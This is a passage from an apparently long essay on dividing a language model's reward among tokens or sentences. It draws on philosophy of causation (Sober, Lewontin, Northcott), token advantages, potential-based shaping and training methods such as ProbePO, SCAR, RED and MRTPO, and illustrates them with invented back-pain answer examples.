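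Kumar and colleagues think that both approaches have serious problems. Averaging over similar cases requires knowing a lot about how the inputs are related. Replacing inputs one by one produces combinations that were not in the model's training data, so the credits partly reflect how the model handles nonsensical inputs. They cite an experiment by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that the Shapley explanations looked fair.

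Texts with parts removed have the same weakness. If a reward model was trained on finished responses, a row of blanks may change its score for reasons that have little to do with the missing words. Other deletions leave a normal sentence with a different meaning. For example, if the units are tokens, the Shapley values depend partly on the scores of texts in which sentence B is missing its "not".

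*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the problem comes from the comparison to games. Any group of players can form a team, but some sets of features should not count when we explain a prediction. We could exclude partial texts that make no sense or reverse the meaning, but we would need a rule for choosing them, and the formula would no longer average over every order.

Having the policy write new text around the parts we keep avoids most of these fragments, but it also changes what the credits measure. A's credit in the second row is only 1 because the policy would probably have recommended ibuprofen anyway. If the policy later learned to include the warning every time, B's credit would fall too, even in an answer with the same words.

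## Credit as the difference a part makes

When the policy fills the gaps in an answer, sentence A, which recommends ibuprofen, can get very little credit, because the policy would probably have recommended ibuprofen anyway. Philosophers illustrate the same problem with a story in which Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have done so if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot killed Moriarty, but in one sense it made no difference, because Moriarty would have died without it.

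*Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988, reprinted 2010), by the philosopher Elliott Sober, uses this story to distinguish how much a cause contributed to an effect from how much difference it made. In physics we can often work out both. Suppose gravity and electricity pull a particle in the same direction. Newton's law gives the gravitational force, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force, and the two add. If gravity supplies 6 units of acceleration and electricity 4, then gravity contributed 6 of the 10, and without it the acceleration would have been 6 units lower. We can work this out from facts about this particle alone.

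Suppose Jane is 165 centimetres tall, and someone asks how many of those centimetres came from her genes and how many from her environment. Sober holds that this question is meaningless. Genes without an environment wouldn't produce Jane at all, and neither would an environment without genes. No law gives the height that genes produce by themselves.

It makes sense to ask whether genes or environment made more difference to Jane's height only if we compare her with a population of people who have other genes and environments. If everyone around her eats well, diet will account for little of the variation in height. If half of them are starving, diet may account for most of it, even though Jane's own growth is the same in both cases.

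### Bricks, mortar and variance

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued against dividing a single result among interacting causes. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can fairly measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. Counting no longer works if one man only prepares mortar for the other to use. The finished wall may contain far more brick than mortar, but Lewontin thought it senseless to conclude from this that the bricklayer contributed more.

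Scientists who face this problem often use the analysis of variance, which divides up the differences within a population instead of a single result. It takes each individual's deviation from the average and assigns part of it to one factor, part to the other, and the rest to their interaction. Lewontin objected that this answers a different question and that the answer holds only for the population studied.

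We can see this with the back-pain scores, leaving out sentence C (the good wishes). A blank page scores 0, A alone scores 2, sentence B (the warning) alone scores 1, and A and B together score 10. In each of two invented collections of answers, B appears in half of the answers that contain A and half of those that don't.

| | Variation due to A | Variation due to B | Variation due to the interaction |
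| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the answers contain A | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| Nine in ten contain A | 16% | 78% | 6% |

The judge gives the same scores in both collections, but A matters more in one and B in the other. When nearly every answer contains A, A can explain little of the variation in scores.

Lewontin also warned that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. In the first collection, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 15.7. If we add A to every answer that lacks it, the variance rises to 16, even though A supposedly accounted for 48 percent of the original variance. This happens because B makes a bigger difference to the score when A is present, so adding A everywhere spreads the scores further apart.

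He was mainly objecting to the use of such figures in arguments about inherited intelligence. Even if differences in genes explained all the variation in a trait within one population, a simple change in the environment could still transform the trait. He pointed out that otherwise nobody could treat an inborn disorder of metabolism.

Lewontin allowed one exception, when the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment and so doesn't depend on the mix of environments. He complained that researchers often assume this additivity without evidence. In one experiment with fruit flies, the genotypes that survived best at one temperature were often not the best at another.

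### Choosing an alternative

Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, agrees that measuring the difference something makes requires a comparison, but thinks that the analysis of variance uses the wrong one. He imagines a farmer whose plants yield 4 units each. A new greenhouse would raise the yield to 6, and a new strain of plant would raise it to 8, but the two together would lower it to 2. She can afford only one. The analysis of variance averages over all four combinations, and by that measure the greenhouse makes a difference but the strain makes none. Yet she should buy the strain, since the bad result of combining the two is irrelevant to her choice.

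Northcott instead uses one formula for every science:

difference made = effect with the cause − effect with the alternative

To find the difference a cause makes, we imagine a reference alternative in its place and keep the background conditions the same, except where switching to the alternative would change them. Holmes's shot made all the difference if the alternative is that nobody fires, but none if the alternative is that Watson fires. Northcott therefore rejects Sober's view that different sciences understand the apportioning of responsibility differently. He thinks they use the same idea of a difference with different alternatives.

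In another of his examples, a corn plant of an expensive strain grows to 145 centimetres with the best fertiliser. It would not have grown without genes or without an environment, so each made a difference of 145 centimetres. But the expensive strain added only 7.5 centimetres compared with the average of the two other strains on sale, while the best fertiliser added 45 compared with the average of the other two fertilisers.

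The two differences of 145 centimetres don't conflict, because neither is a share of the plant's height. Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, calls it a mistake to assume that causes must divide a fixed amount of causal credit. On the usual account of Waterloo, neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone. Each army therefore made the whole difference between victory and no victory, and this would be true even if the British had ten times as many men. Similarly, when we remove one sentence at a time from the back-pain answer, the losses add up to more than its score.

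Northcott seems right that a single alternative is enough, so we don't always need a whole population. But his formula doesn't let us answer the question about Jane's centimetres, because it doesn't divide her height into shares. It also gives no result until someone names the alternative.

### Two causes of one cancer

Courts sometimes need to divide responsibility among causes anyway. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, consider a worker who smoked, breathed asbestos and developed lung cancer. In the Norwegian data they use, the lung cancer rate was 0.12 percent with neither exposure, 0.95 percent with smoking alone, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone and 4.51 percent with both.

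If neither exposure ever prevents cancer and no hidden factor distorts the comparison, the rates imply that about 2.7 percent of the patients with both exposures would have developed cancer with neither. Between 67 and 79 percent developed it only because they had both. For the rest, one exposure would have been enough. The rates can't narrow that range because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same worker with different exposures.

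A court also needs a rule for dividing responsibility in each kind of case. Luo and colleagues try four:

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divide equally between the exposures that played a part | 51.8% | 45.6% | 2.7% |
| Leave a large share for the worker's own vulnerability | 32.6% | 30.1% | 37.4% |
| Lean towards blaming smoking | 61.2–62.4% | 35.2–36.5% | 2.4% |
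| Lean towards blaming the workplace | 40.2–41.4% | 56.2–57.4% | 2.4% |

The ranges in the last two rows come from what the rates leave unknown, and they are only about 1.2 points wide. The choice of rule moves smoking's share by about 30 points and can change which exposure gets most of the blame. More knowledge wouldn't remove this disagreement. Even for a worker who certainly needed both exposures to fall ill, the equal rule gives smoking 50 percent, the vulnerability rule 30 percent and the workplace rule 40 percent. (The equal rule gives the same result as the Shapley value of the four rates.)

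Facts can still determine which exposure gets the larger share. When Luo and colleagues raised the rate for asbestos alone to a hypothetical 4 percent, close to the rate for both exposures, asbestos got more of the responsibility than smoking under all four rules. Their method calculates shares from a rule and a set of rates, but they say they don't try to determine which rule a court should use.

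### The advantage of a token

For a language model, nobody has to invent a reference alternative, because the policy already gives a probability to every token that could have come next. The value of a prefix, written V, is the average final score if the policy continues from there. The advantage of a token is the change in value when the policy writes it:

advantage = V(prefix with the token) − V(prefix)

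The value of the prefix is the probability-weighted average over everything the policy might write next, so the advantage compares the token with what the policy would have written there on average.

Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ProbePO*, give a short proof that the advantages along a response add up. Let V₀ be the value before the first token, V₁ the value after it, and so on to V_T after the last. Then

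(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_{T−1}) = V_T − V₀

Each value in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. After the last token nothing remains uncertain, so V_T is the response's score. The advantages therefore add up to the score minus the score expected at the start. This requires that the policy stay the same throughout and that the judge score only the finished response.

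Northcott gives a similar example outside computing. If one link in a chain of causes raises the probability of an event from 0.1 to 0.2, and a later link raises it from 0.2 to 0.7, the later link mattered more, though not because it came later. Differences measured in sequence like this add up to the total change, unlike the differences from removing each sentence of a finished answer.

### The same text under different policies

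Suppose a policy opens its answer about back pain with A half the time. Otherwise it writes answers that score 2 on average. After A, it adds B half the time and leaves B out half the time. (These probabilities are invented, like the scores.)

After the policy writes A, the final score is equally likely to be 10 or 2, so the value is 6. Before it writes anything, it is equally likely to reach that value of 6 or to end with an average score of 2, so the value is 4. A raises the value from 4 to 6, so its credit is 2. B raises it from 6 to 10, so its credit is 4. C doesn't change the value, so its credit is 0. The credits add up to 6, which is the final score of 10 minus the 4 expected at the start.

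Now suppose the policy follows A with B nine times in ten. The value after A is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and the value at the start is halfway between 9.2 and 2, or 5.6. The credit for A is now 3.6, and the credit for B is only 0.8.

| Policy | Value at the start | Value after A | A earns | B earns | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B follows A half the time | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B follows A nine times in ten | 5.6 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
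| Almost always stops at once, even after A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The user gets the same three sentences every time, and the judge gives them the same 10 points, but B gets twice as much credit as A under one policy, and A gets 4.5 times as much as B under another. When the warning nearly always follows the recommendation, writing A already makes most of the benefit likely, and the advantage gives A credit for that too. Luo and colleagues mention a very different rule from advertising, which credits a sale entirely to the last advert the customer clicked.

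The last row of the table matches the division we get by adding A and then B to a blank page. That division is therefore a special case of the advantage, in which the policy hardly ever writes anything.

The credit can even change sign. If the policy's answers without A averaged 9 instead of 2, and B followed A half the time, the value at the start would be 7.5. A would lower it to 6, so its credit would be −1.5. Recommending ibuprofen would have been a worse opening than the policy's usual alternative, even though the answer scored 10.

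For a fixed policy, the advantage avoids some of the problems with the Shapley value. If we cut A into two tokens, their advantages still add up to A's, and B's credit doesn't change. Adding the same number to every score leaves the advantages unchanged. The judge also never has to score a row of blanks, because every text it scores is one the policy could have written.

But a token that the policy is almost certain to write gets almost no credit, however much the answer depends on it. Suppose the policy has written A and the word "Do", and the next token is "not" 99 times in 100. With "not", the answer will score 10. Without it, the answer will be an instruction to combine the two drugs and will score 0. The value before "not" is 9.9, so the word gets a credit of 0.1. If the policy wrote "not" only half the time, the word would get 5.

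### Estimating the advantage

Nobody can calculate these values exactly for a real model, because a prefix has too many possible continuations. Trainers can estimate them by stopping at a prefix, having the policy finish the response several times, and averaging the scores. The difference between the averages at two successive points estimates the credit of the text between them.

VinePPO, a method published in 2025, did this at every boundary between the steps of a solution. When Hu and colleagues ran it on mathematics problems, it used nine continuations at each boundary, or about 27,000 extra for each update of the model. Their method, ProbePO, used at most 2,560. It chooses boundaries where the model's prediction of what came next was uncertain and samples eight continuations from each. In that comparison, ProbePO took about a quarter of VinePPO's computing time and averaged 19.3 percent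 accuracy on six tests, compared with 17.3 percent for VinePPO.

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate. If scores run from 0 to 1, the standard error, a measure of the typical error, can be as large as 0.18 for one estimate and 0.25 for the difference between two. Reducing the standard error of a single estimate to 0.01 could take 2,500 continuations. Many steps in a solution hardly change the chance of success, so the error can be larger than the effect of the step.

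ProbePO therefore adjusts the raw differences. It first moves each estimate a third of the way towards the average score of the group of responses. It then shifts the credits within each response so that their average over all tokens equals the single number GRPO would have given each token.

Hu and colleagues checked how much these adjusted credits depended on the number of continuations. In one response, the model counted the three-step paths between opposite corners of a cube. It began well, digressed into a search through the corners, and then found the right answer. With eight continuations at each boundary, these three segments got credits of +0.34, −0.41 and +0.72. With 32, they got +0.41, −0.10 and +0.53. The search's credit was still negative, but only about a quarter as large.

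The other response reached the right answer to a geometry problem and then replaced it with a wrong one. The final segment got by far the largest penalty, −2.89 with eight continuations and −3.24 with 32. The two earlier segments were tied at −1.08 with eight continuations but got −1.37 and −0.80 with 32. Two examples are too few to show how often the signs hold up, but they suggest that we shouldn't rely much on the exact size of a token's credit when it is based on eight samples.

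This uncertainty differs from the disagreement between the four rules for lung cancer. The advantage has a definite size for a given policy and judge, and more continuations bring the estimate closer to it.

### When the evidence is enough

Zhang states two propositions about what such experiments and records can establish. According to the first, we can measure the credit of an action by going back to the situation just before it and comparing what follows the action with what follows a stated alternative. The action may be a token, a sentence or the use of a tool. Several conditions apply:

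- Both branches must start from the same state, including anything that the text doesn't record.
- The action and the alternative must both be possible there, and must mean the same thing each time.
- The same policy must continue both branches, and the same judge must score them under the same rules.

The average difference in score is then an unbiased estimate of the action's credit, meaning that it is not systematically too high or too low. This credit is relative to that alternative and that way of continuing, so changing either one changes what we are measuring.

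For a chatbot that only writes an answer, these conditions are fairly easy to meet, because the trainer can give the policy the same prefix again. Zhang notes, however, that feeding the text back through a model can differ slightly from resuming the original computation, and recommends repeating identical branches to see how much the results vary on their own. The problem is greater when a model works with outside systems, because feeding it the earlier text won't restore a file it has already deleted.

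The second proposition is that records alone, without a restored state or further assumptions, may not show even whether an action helped or hurt, as with the hidden coin toss. In a medical version, a doctor gives a drug to half of her patients and every patient recovers, but the log doesn't record what she saw when she examined them.

In one possible world, the patients who got the drug would have stayed ill without it, and the others would have recovered either way. Giving the drug to everyone instead of nobody would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 100%. In another possible world, everyone recovers without the drug, but it would have harmed the patients who didn't get it, so giving it to everyone instead of nobody would lower the recovery rate from 100% to 50%. Both worlds produce the same log, in which every patient recovers, and a longer log wouldn't help tell them apart.

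Sampling from a language model can avoid this problem for ordinary text. The software draws each token at random, so the choice of token after a given prefix works like a small randomized trial. But a long prefix rarely occurs twice in a log, so a trainer would usually have to generate other continuations on purpose.

### Whether the model's own policy is the right comparison

The policy is arguably the natural reference alternative. If the model had not written A, it would have written something else, and its probabilities describe what that would probably have been. Similarly, Watson's plan to shoot is part of the situation in which Holmes fired. A blank page is a much more artificial comparison, because a chatbot that doesn't recommend ibuprofen almost always says something else.

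This makes the policy the right comparison for measuring what a particular choice changed for a particular model, but a less suitable one for measuring what a sentence does for the reader. If two models write the same answer word for word, the warning can get 4 points for one model and 0.8 for the other, even though it is equally useful to a reader who takes blood thinners.

Northcott gives the example of a fire that needs both oxygen and a gas leak. We usually blame the leak, because we compare the fire with normal days, when there is oxygen but no leak. An engineer designing a storage tank might compare the fire with a tank full of nitrogen and focus more on the oxygen. In the back-pain answer, a warning that the policy always writes is like the oxygen on a normal day. If training taught the policy to write A and B every time, neither sentence would get any credit, though the answer would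 still score 10.

It also isn't always clear which policy is the model's own. Training changes the policy with every update, and sampling settings that make improbable tokens more or less common also change it, without changing the network. In Hu and colleagues' tests of their smallest model, a program stepped in when a continuation was about to run out of room, prompting the model for an answer if it had not given one. This affected about 2 percent of continuations in a later check, and Hu and colleagues point out that the averages then estimate the value of a slightly different policy.

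Zhang asks researchers to state their reference alternative and show that their conclusions hold under other plausible choices. In the back-pain answer, the claims that B matters more than A and that A helped both fail this test. The claim that B helped is more robust. If the policy can follow A only with B, C or nothing, the value after A lies between 2 and 10, so B's credit lies between 0 and 8 points.

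## Dividing a score only to train a model

An engineer may not care that the credit for sentence B, the warning about blood thinners, could be anywhere between 0 and 8 points. On the pragmatic view, dividing a score is just a way to train a model, and a division is good if training with it produces a better model. The engineer can give the warning 4.5 points without believing it earned them, just as a firm can charge overheads to a department without believing the department caused them.

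This avoids Thomas's argument because the engineer makes no claim about what each part earned. The choice of division still matters, since some divisions can't change which model is best, while others can steer training towards worse answers. We can often tell which kind a division is before training a model.

### What scores for whole responses leave open

One way to assign credit to individual tokens with little computation is to have a reward model score unfinished responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that these scores may be meaningless. A reward model trained only on comparisons between full responses can give an unfinished response any score, because none of those comparisons involves that score.

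In their extreme example, a reward model gives every full response the right score and every shorter prefix a score of 0. This model fits the comparisons as well as any other. That is a serious problem for reward-guided text generation, which leaves the language model unchanged and uses a reward model to adjust the probability of each next token. If every prefix scores 0, the adjustment does nothing until the last token, when the rest of the answer is already written.

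Real reward models probably don't give prefixes wild values, since they tend to score similar texts similarly, but training on full responses does nothing to correct a bad value. Rashid and colleagues therefore train the reward model on prefixes too. When people prefer one response to another, each prefix of the preferred response is treated as better than the prefix of the same length from the other. With enough data, the gap between two prefixes' scores gives the odds that a response starting with the first will be preferred to a response starting with the second. In their tests, the resulting model guided text generation better than a reward model trained only on full responses.

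The new values are not arbitrary, but they depend on the data. Sentence A, which recommends ibuprofen, gets a high value if the responses that start with A usually win in the data. If most of those responses left out the warning, the same sentence would get a lower value.

One could instead try to infer the reward for each step from people's preferences. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two theories of how people choose between short stretches of behaviour. The usual theory is that people prefer the stretch with the larger sum of rewards. The other is that they prefer the stretch with less regret, meaning that its choices are closer to the best possible ones. Suppose one stretch shows a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first stretch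 has the larger sum, because the scrape lowers the second's reward. But the second has less regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did in a simple driving-style task on a grid. They also proved that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret would identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, whereas preferences based on summed reward sometimes would not.

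The two theories make the same predictions when both sequences start from the same place, run to the end and have no chance events between steps. Two complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions, since choosing a token only adds it to the end of the text. People's preferences then depend only on the totals, so credits of 5.5 and 4.5 for A and B predict the same choices as credits of 100 and −90.

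Watching a perfectly trained model would not single out one division of the score either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that balances reward against variety in its choices. They prove that whatever values an observer assigns to the situations the agent might face, exactly one set of rewards fits both those values and the agent's behaviour.

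Suppose there are 100 prefixes, each with two possible next tokens. That makes 200 unknown rewards, but the policy gives only 100 independent probabilities, because the two probabilities at each prefix add up to one. We can therefore choose 100 numbers freely, one for each prefix.

We can sometimes recover the rewards, up to a constant, by watching the same agent in sufficiently different environments. That seems unlikely to help with ordinary text, where adding a token always changes the prefix in the same way.

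### Divisions that do no harm

Suppose the credits c₁ to c_T along every response add up to that response's score R:

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T = R

If the credits given to a response's parts add up to its score, any policy's average total credit equals its average score. Dividing the scores therefore doesn't change how policies rank or which one is best. This is true even if the division is absurd, such as giving 1,000 points to the first comma and −990 to the last word of a response that scored 10. The ranking also stays the same if we subtract a constant from the score of every response to the same prompt.

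But training improves a policy one choice at a time rather than by comparing all possible policies, and many training methods credit each choice only with the rewards that come with it and after it. This usually makes sense, because the next token can't change what the policy has already written, so counting earlier rewards would only add noise.

To be safe with such a method, a division also has to preserve the comparison between possible next steps. A technique called potential-based shaping does this. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that it leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. Applied to text, it gives each prefix a number φ, called its potential, and sets

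credit of a token = φ(prefix with the token) − φ(prefix)

We set the potential φ of a full response equal to its score R. The credits from any prefix to the end then add up to R − φ(prefix), because the potentials in between cancel. Since φ(prefix) is the same for every continuation of that prefix, subtracting it doesn't change the differences between their scores.

The potentials can otherwise be anything. If each prefix's potential is the average score the policy would get by continuing from it, the credits are the tokens' advantages. If the potentials are a reward model's arbitrary values for the prefixes, the credits may describe the tokens badly but still preserve the gaps.

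### A division that favours the worse answer

A division can keep every total and still mislead a learner. To show this, we can construct an example by adding a new sentence to the answer about back pain:

- D: "A heat pack and a short walk can ease the stiffness."

Suppose D scores 5 alone and 7 with A. The policy has written A and can finish with either B or D. B is better because A and B together score 10.

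D adds 5 points whether or not A is there, so its Shapley value is 5, and A gets the other 2. If the policy writes B instead, A gets 5.5 and B gets 4.5, as before. In each case the credits add up to the full score, which is 7 with D and 10 with B. But a learner that counts only the credit from this point on compares 5 for D with 4.5 for B, and moves towards D.

Suppose the policy currently chooses each sentence half the time. The average credit still to come is 4.75, so D is 0.25 above average and B is 0.25 below. Training therefore makes D more likely. D stays half a point ahead of B as the probabilities change, so this continues until the policy almost always writes the answer that scores 7.

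Choosing B also raises A's credit by 3.5 points, from 2 to 5.5. The learner ignores this increase because A comes earlier. The extra credit may make A more likely, but it doesn't help the learner choose between B and D.

Here is how some other divisions handle the same choice:

| Division | Credits for A and B | Credits for A and D | B's lead over D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole score at the end | 0 and 10 | 0 and 7 | 3 |
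| Shapley value | 5.5 and 4.5 | 2 and 5 | −0.5 |
| Equal share for each sentence | 5 and 5 | 3.5 and 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Potential of 2 after A | 2 and 8 | 2 and 5 | 3 |
| Potential of −50 after A | −50 and 60 | −50 and 57 | 3 |

Both divisions based on potentials keep the true gap of 3 points, even when A's potential is silly, because A gets the same credit whatever comes next. Shapley credit would also be safe if the sentences did not interact, because A would then get the same credit with B as with D.

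Equal shares happen to favour the right sentence here, but they can fail when sentences differ in length. Suppose each word is a token and gets an equal share of the score. A has 6 words and B has 8, so B's words get 8/14 of 10 points, or about 5.7. If D had 30 words, they would get 30/36 of 7 points, or about 5.8, and the learner would move towards D just because it was longer. GRPO avoids this mistake by basing every token's update on the whole score.

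The example assumes that the learner accurately estimates the credit still to come, doesn't discount later rewards, and gets no other reward at the end. It doesn't show how often such cases arise in real training.

SCAR, a method that trains models with Shapley credits, comes with a theorem that using these credits doesn't change the best policy. That is true, because the credits keep every total. Cao and colleagues appeal to potential-based shaping in their proof, but they show only that the totals are equal. Shapley credits can't in general come from potentials of prefixes, because A's credit is 5.5 or 2 depending on what the policy writes after A. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't extend to a learner that ignores earlier credit.

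SCAR uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm that evaluates each token by the rewards at and after it. In two of its three tasks, however, SCAR gives 20 percent of the score at the end and divides only the rest. The credit still to come is then 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.6 for B and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4 for D. The learner now moves towards B, the better answer, though B's lead is only 0.2 points instead of 3. For summaries, SCAR divides the whole score, so the mistake would remain.

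SCAR still trained better models than the undivided reward did in all three tasks. Either cases like this one are uncommon in those tasks, or faster learning more than makes up for them.

### What happens in training

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a division that does come from potentials. A reward model can produce a number after every token, and RED credits each token with the change in that number. The credits add up to the response's score minus the score for the prompt alone, and the prompt's score is the same for every response to it. RED is therefore safe even if the numbers for prefixes are as arbitrary as Rashid and colleagues' theorem allows.

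The table shows results for three models on question answering. The first two columns of figures give average scores from a reward model. The last two compare each model's answers before and after this training, and show how much more often GPT-4 judged the trained model's answer better than worse.

| Model | Score, ordinary PPO | Score, RED | Wins minus losses, ordinary PPO | Wins minus losses, RED |
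| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | 2 points | 39 points |
| LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | 12.5 points | 13 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | 6.5 points | 5 points |

RED raised the reward model's scores for all three, but GPT-4's evaluations showed a clear improvement only in the oldest model. In a different test that combined rewards for helpfulness and safety, adding RED to another training algorithm raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but cut the share of safe answers from 44 to 37 percent.

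The same experiments show that a method can preserve the total score and still train a model poorly. LLaMA-7B scored −0.43 after training with Chan and colleagues' method, which divides the score according to the reward model's attention, compared with 1.46 after ordinary PPO. Li and colleagues suspect that attention doesn't reflect what affected the score. Another possible reason is that the attention weights come from the finished response, so an earlier token's credit can depend on later tokens, as in the example with A and D.

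Li and colleagues also added random noise to RED's credit for every token except the last, then adjusted the last token's credit to keep the total the same. Even when the noise varied as much as the credits, training worked better than with an undivided reward.

Random noise is fairly harmless because it is as likely to favour B as D, so it tends to cancel out over many responses. But the Shapley credits in the example favour D by half a point every time, so more samples would only make the learner more likely to settle on the wrong choice.

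### Weights instead of shares

Some methods calculate one advantage for the whole response, as GRPO does, and then multiply it by a different weight for each token, rather than giving the learner separate credits to add up. Keeping the total weight constant stops the overall update from growing, but we can't use the argument about equal totals to show that the best policy stays the same.

Lafuente-Mercado compared several such weightings on school mathematics problems. One gives more weight to improbable tokens, another to tokens after which the model's predictions of what comes next become more certain, and a third to tokens whose probability has changed since training began. The models were trained through an adapter, a small set of added parameters that change while the original model stays fixed. His own rule, ARCA, gives more weight to tokens where the adapter most changes the model's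 internal calculations.

| Weighting | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in four attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 62.0% | 67.5% |
| Improbable tokens | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| Tokens that reduce uncertainty | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Tokens whose probability changed | 56.5% | 67.0% |
| ARCA | 59.0% | 68.0% |

Equal weights did best on one attempt. But he trained each version only once, and the gap between equal weights and ARCA is just six of the 200 test problems. He describes the experiment as a check on how the weights behave, not as a broad comparison. The rule for improbable tokens does look worse, and it concentrated weight so heavily that only about 5 percent of the tokens effectively counted.

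*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) provides stronger evidence that the choice of tokens matters. Its method, MRTPO, is for tasks with several automatic checks. For example, a model that turns questions into database queries gets separate rewards for using the right format, writing a query that runs, and getting the right result. If the query uses "at least 30" instead of "more than 30", only the last check fails, so there is no reason to penalize the formatting.

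To find the relevant tokens for each check, MRTPO runs the model over its finished response twice. The input for the first run also includes the information behind all the checks, such as the correct query or an error message, and the input for the second leaves out the information for one check. The tokens whose predicted probabilities change most between the two runs get more of that check's reward or penalty. MRTPO weights half of each advantage this way and applies the other half equally to all tokens.

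Zhai and colleagues then changed only where the weights went. These are the average accuracies on six sets of database questions, using a model with 7 billion parameters:

| How the weights were placed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Equally on all tokens | 71.55% |
| On the tokens relevant to each check | 73.15% |
| On the tokens relevant to the checks taken together | 72.56% |
| Same weights as MRTPO, in shuffled positions | 71.03% |

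Shuffling the weights kept them just as uneven but removed the benefit, so the improvement came from putting them in the right places. The gain was small but larger than the variation between training runs. When the task was calling software tools, final accuracy was close to the result with equal weights, but the model learned the required format much faster. After ten training steps, it used the right format in 97 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent with equal weights. Each training step took 10 to 20 percent longer.

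### When the less accurate credit works better

The weights in MRTPO trained a better model, but that does not prove they were correct. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which that inference fails.

The P2T method starts with a process reward model's scores for the steps of a mathematical solution. It estimates each token's influence by calculating roughly how much the step's score would change if a meaningless token replaced it. Every token then gets the step's reward plus a bonus proportional to the size of its influence.

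The bonus depends on the size of the influence but not on its direction. Suppose a step has a reward of 1 and one token accounts for 40 percent of the total influence on it. With the usual settings, this token gets 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2, even if it lowered the step's score and the step succeeded anyway. Wu and colleagues also tried a signed version, which would give such a harmful token 0.8.

The signed version seems to describe the token better, but it trained a slightly worse model. Average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems was 48.0 percent with a reward for the final answer only, 50.6 percent after adding rewards for steps, 52.6 percent with signed token credit, and 53.8 percent with unsigned credit. Wu and colleagues suggest that the bonuses and penalties in the signed version may not balance within a step. A trainer who used the unsigned credits to describe the solution would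 count some harmful tokens as helpful.

The result also depended heavily on which meaningless token was used. A padding token, which programs use to fill empty space, gave 53.8 percent. A token that marks the end of a conversational turn gave 50.3 percent, slightly worse than using no token credit at all. The meaningless token is a reference alternative, like the blank page or the policy's usual continuation. Wu and colleagues chose it partly because it seemed neutral, and they could then check which choice trained best. But that check can't show that padding is the right comparison for every purpose.

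### The sum or the weakest step

A trainer who rewards individual steps also has to decide how to combine the rewards, usually by adding them up. Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2025 to take the minimum instead, so that the lowest step reward sets the score for the whole solution.

Suppose a process reward model scores two solutions to the same problem, with these invented results:

| | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
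| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solution with a serious mistake | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Shorter, sound solution | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The solution with the mistake has the higher sum. A policy could also raise the sum by adding easy steps that don't help solve the problem, such as restating it, whereas adding steps can never raise the minimum.

The minimum makes sense for a proof, since one false step invalidates it. It makes less sense when mistakes can be repaired, as when two sign errors cancel. It also gives a solution with one bad step the same score as a solution with five equally bad ones.

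The sum and the minimum each combine separate scores into a total, rather than dividing an existing score. The best solution under one rule may therefore not be the best under the other. The argument that the best policy stays the same when totals are equal doesn't apply here, because the two rules produce different totals. A trainer who chooses between them is deciding what counts as a good solution, as well as how to teach it.

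### Whether better training shows that the credit was right

If "credit" just means the weight that trains the best model, experiments can settle which way of assigning credit is better, but only for a particular model, task, amount of computation and measure of success. In the tests of SCAR, equal shares worked better than an undivided reward for film reviews but worse for helpful answers. Dividing the reward may simply have made learning easier or harder, so these results need not reflect anything about the meaning of the reviews or answers.

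Success in training is poor evidence that the credits were correct in any other sense. Many different potentials preserve the same gaps between next steps, so any of them could train a good model, but they can't all describe what each token contributed. Credits with a lot of random noise also work. Bad results are only slightly more informative, because they may mean that the credits were misleading, but correct credits can also fail if they take a lot of computation to estimate or vary too much from one sample to the next.

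If a token's credit means the difference it made, comparing continuations from the same prefix tests that credit more directly. Zhang argues that the outputs of reward models and similar tools are only proxies for such differences until someone checks them against such a comparison.

Sometimes the task itself shows which tokens matter. Zhai and colleagues looked at instructions to end a response with a particular phrase, which a program verifies by checking only that phrase. In one model's responses that followed the instruction, the phrase made up 4.4 percent of the tokens and got 39.6 percent of the weight that MRTPO assigns by relevance. That is nine times the phrase's share of the tokens, but most of the weight still went to tokens the program doesn't check.

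## Whether human judges agree about the parts

A program can check whether a response ends with a required phrase, but for most texts we have to ask people which parts are good or bad. If the parts of a text make definite contributions to its overall quality, and people can perceive them, then people who judge the text independently should pick out the same parts, and their judgments of those parts should predict the overall scores. If any division is just a convention, people who don't share the convention should often disagree.

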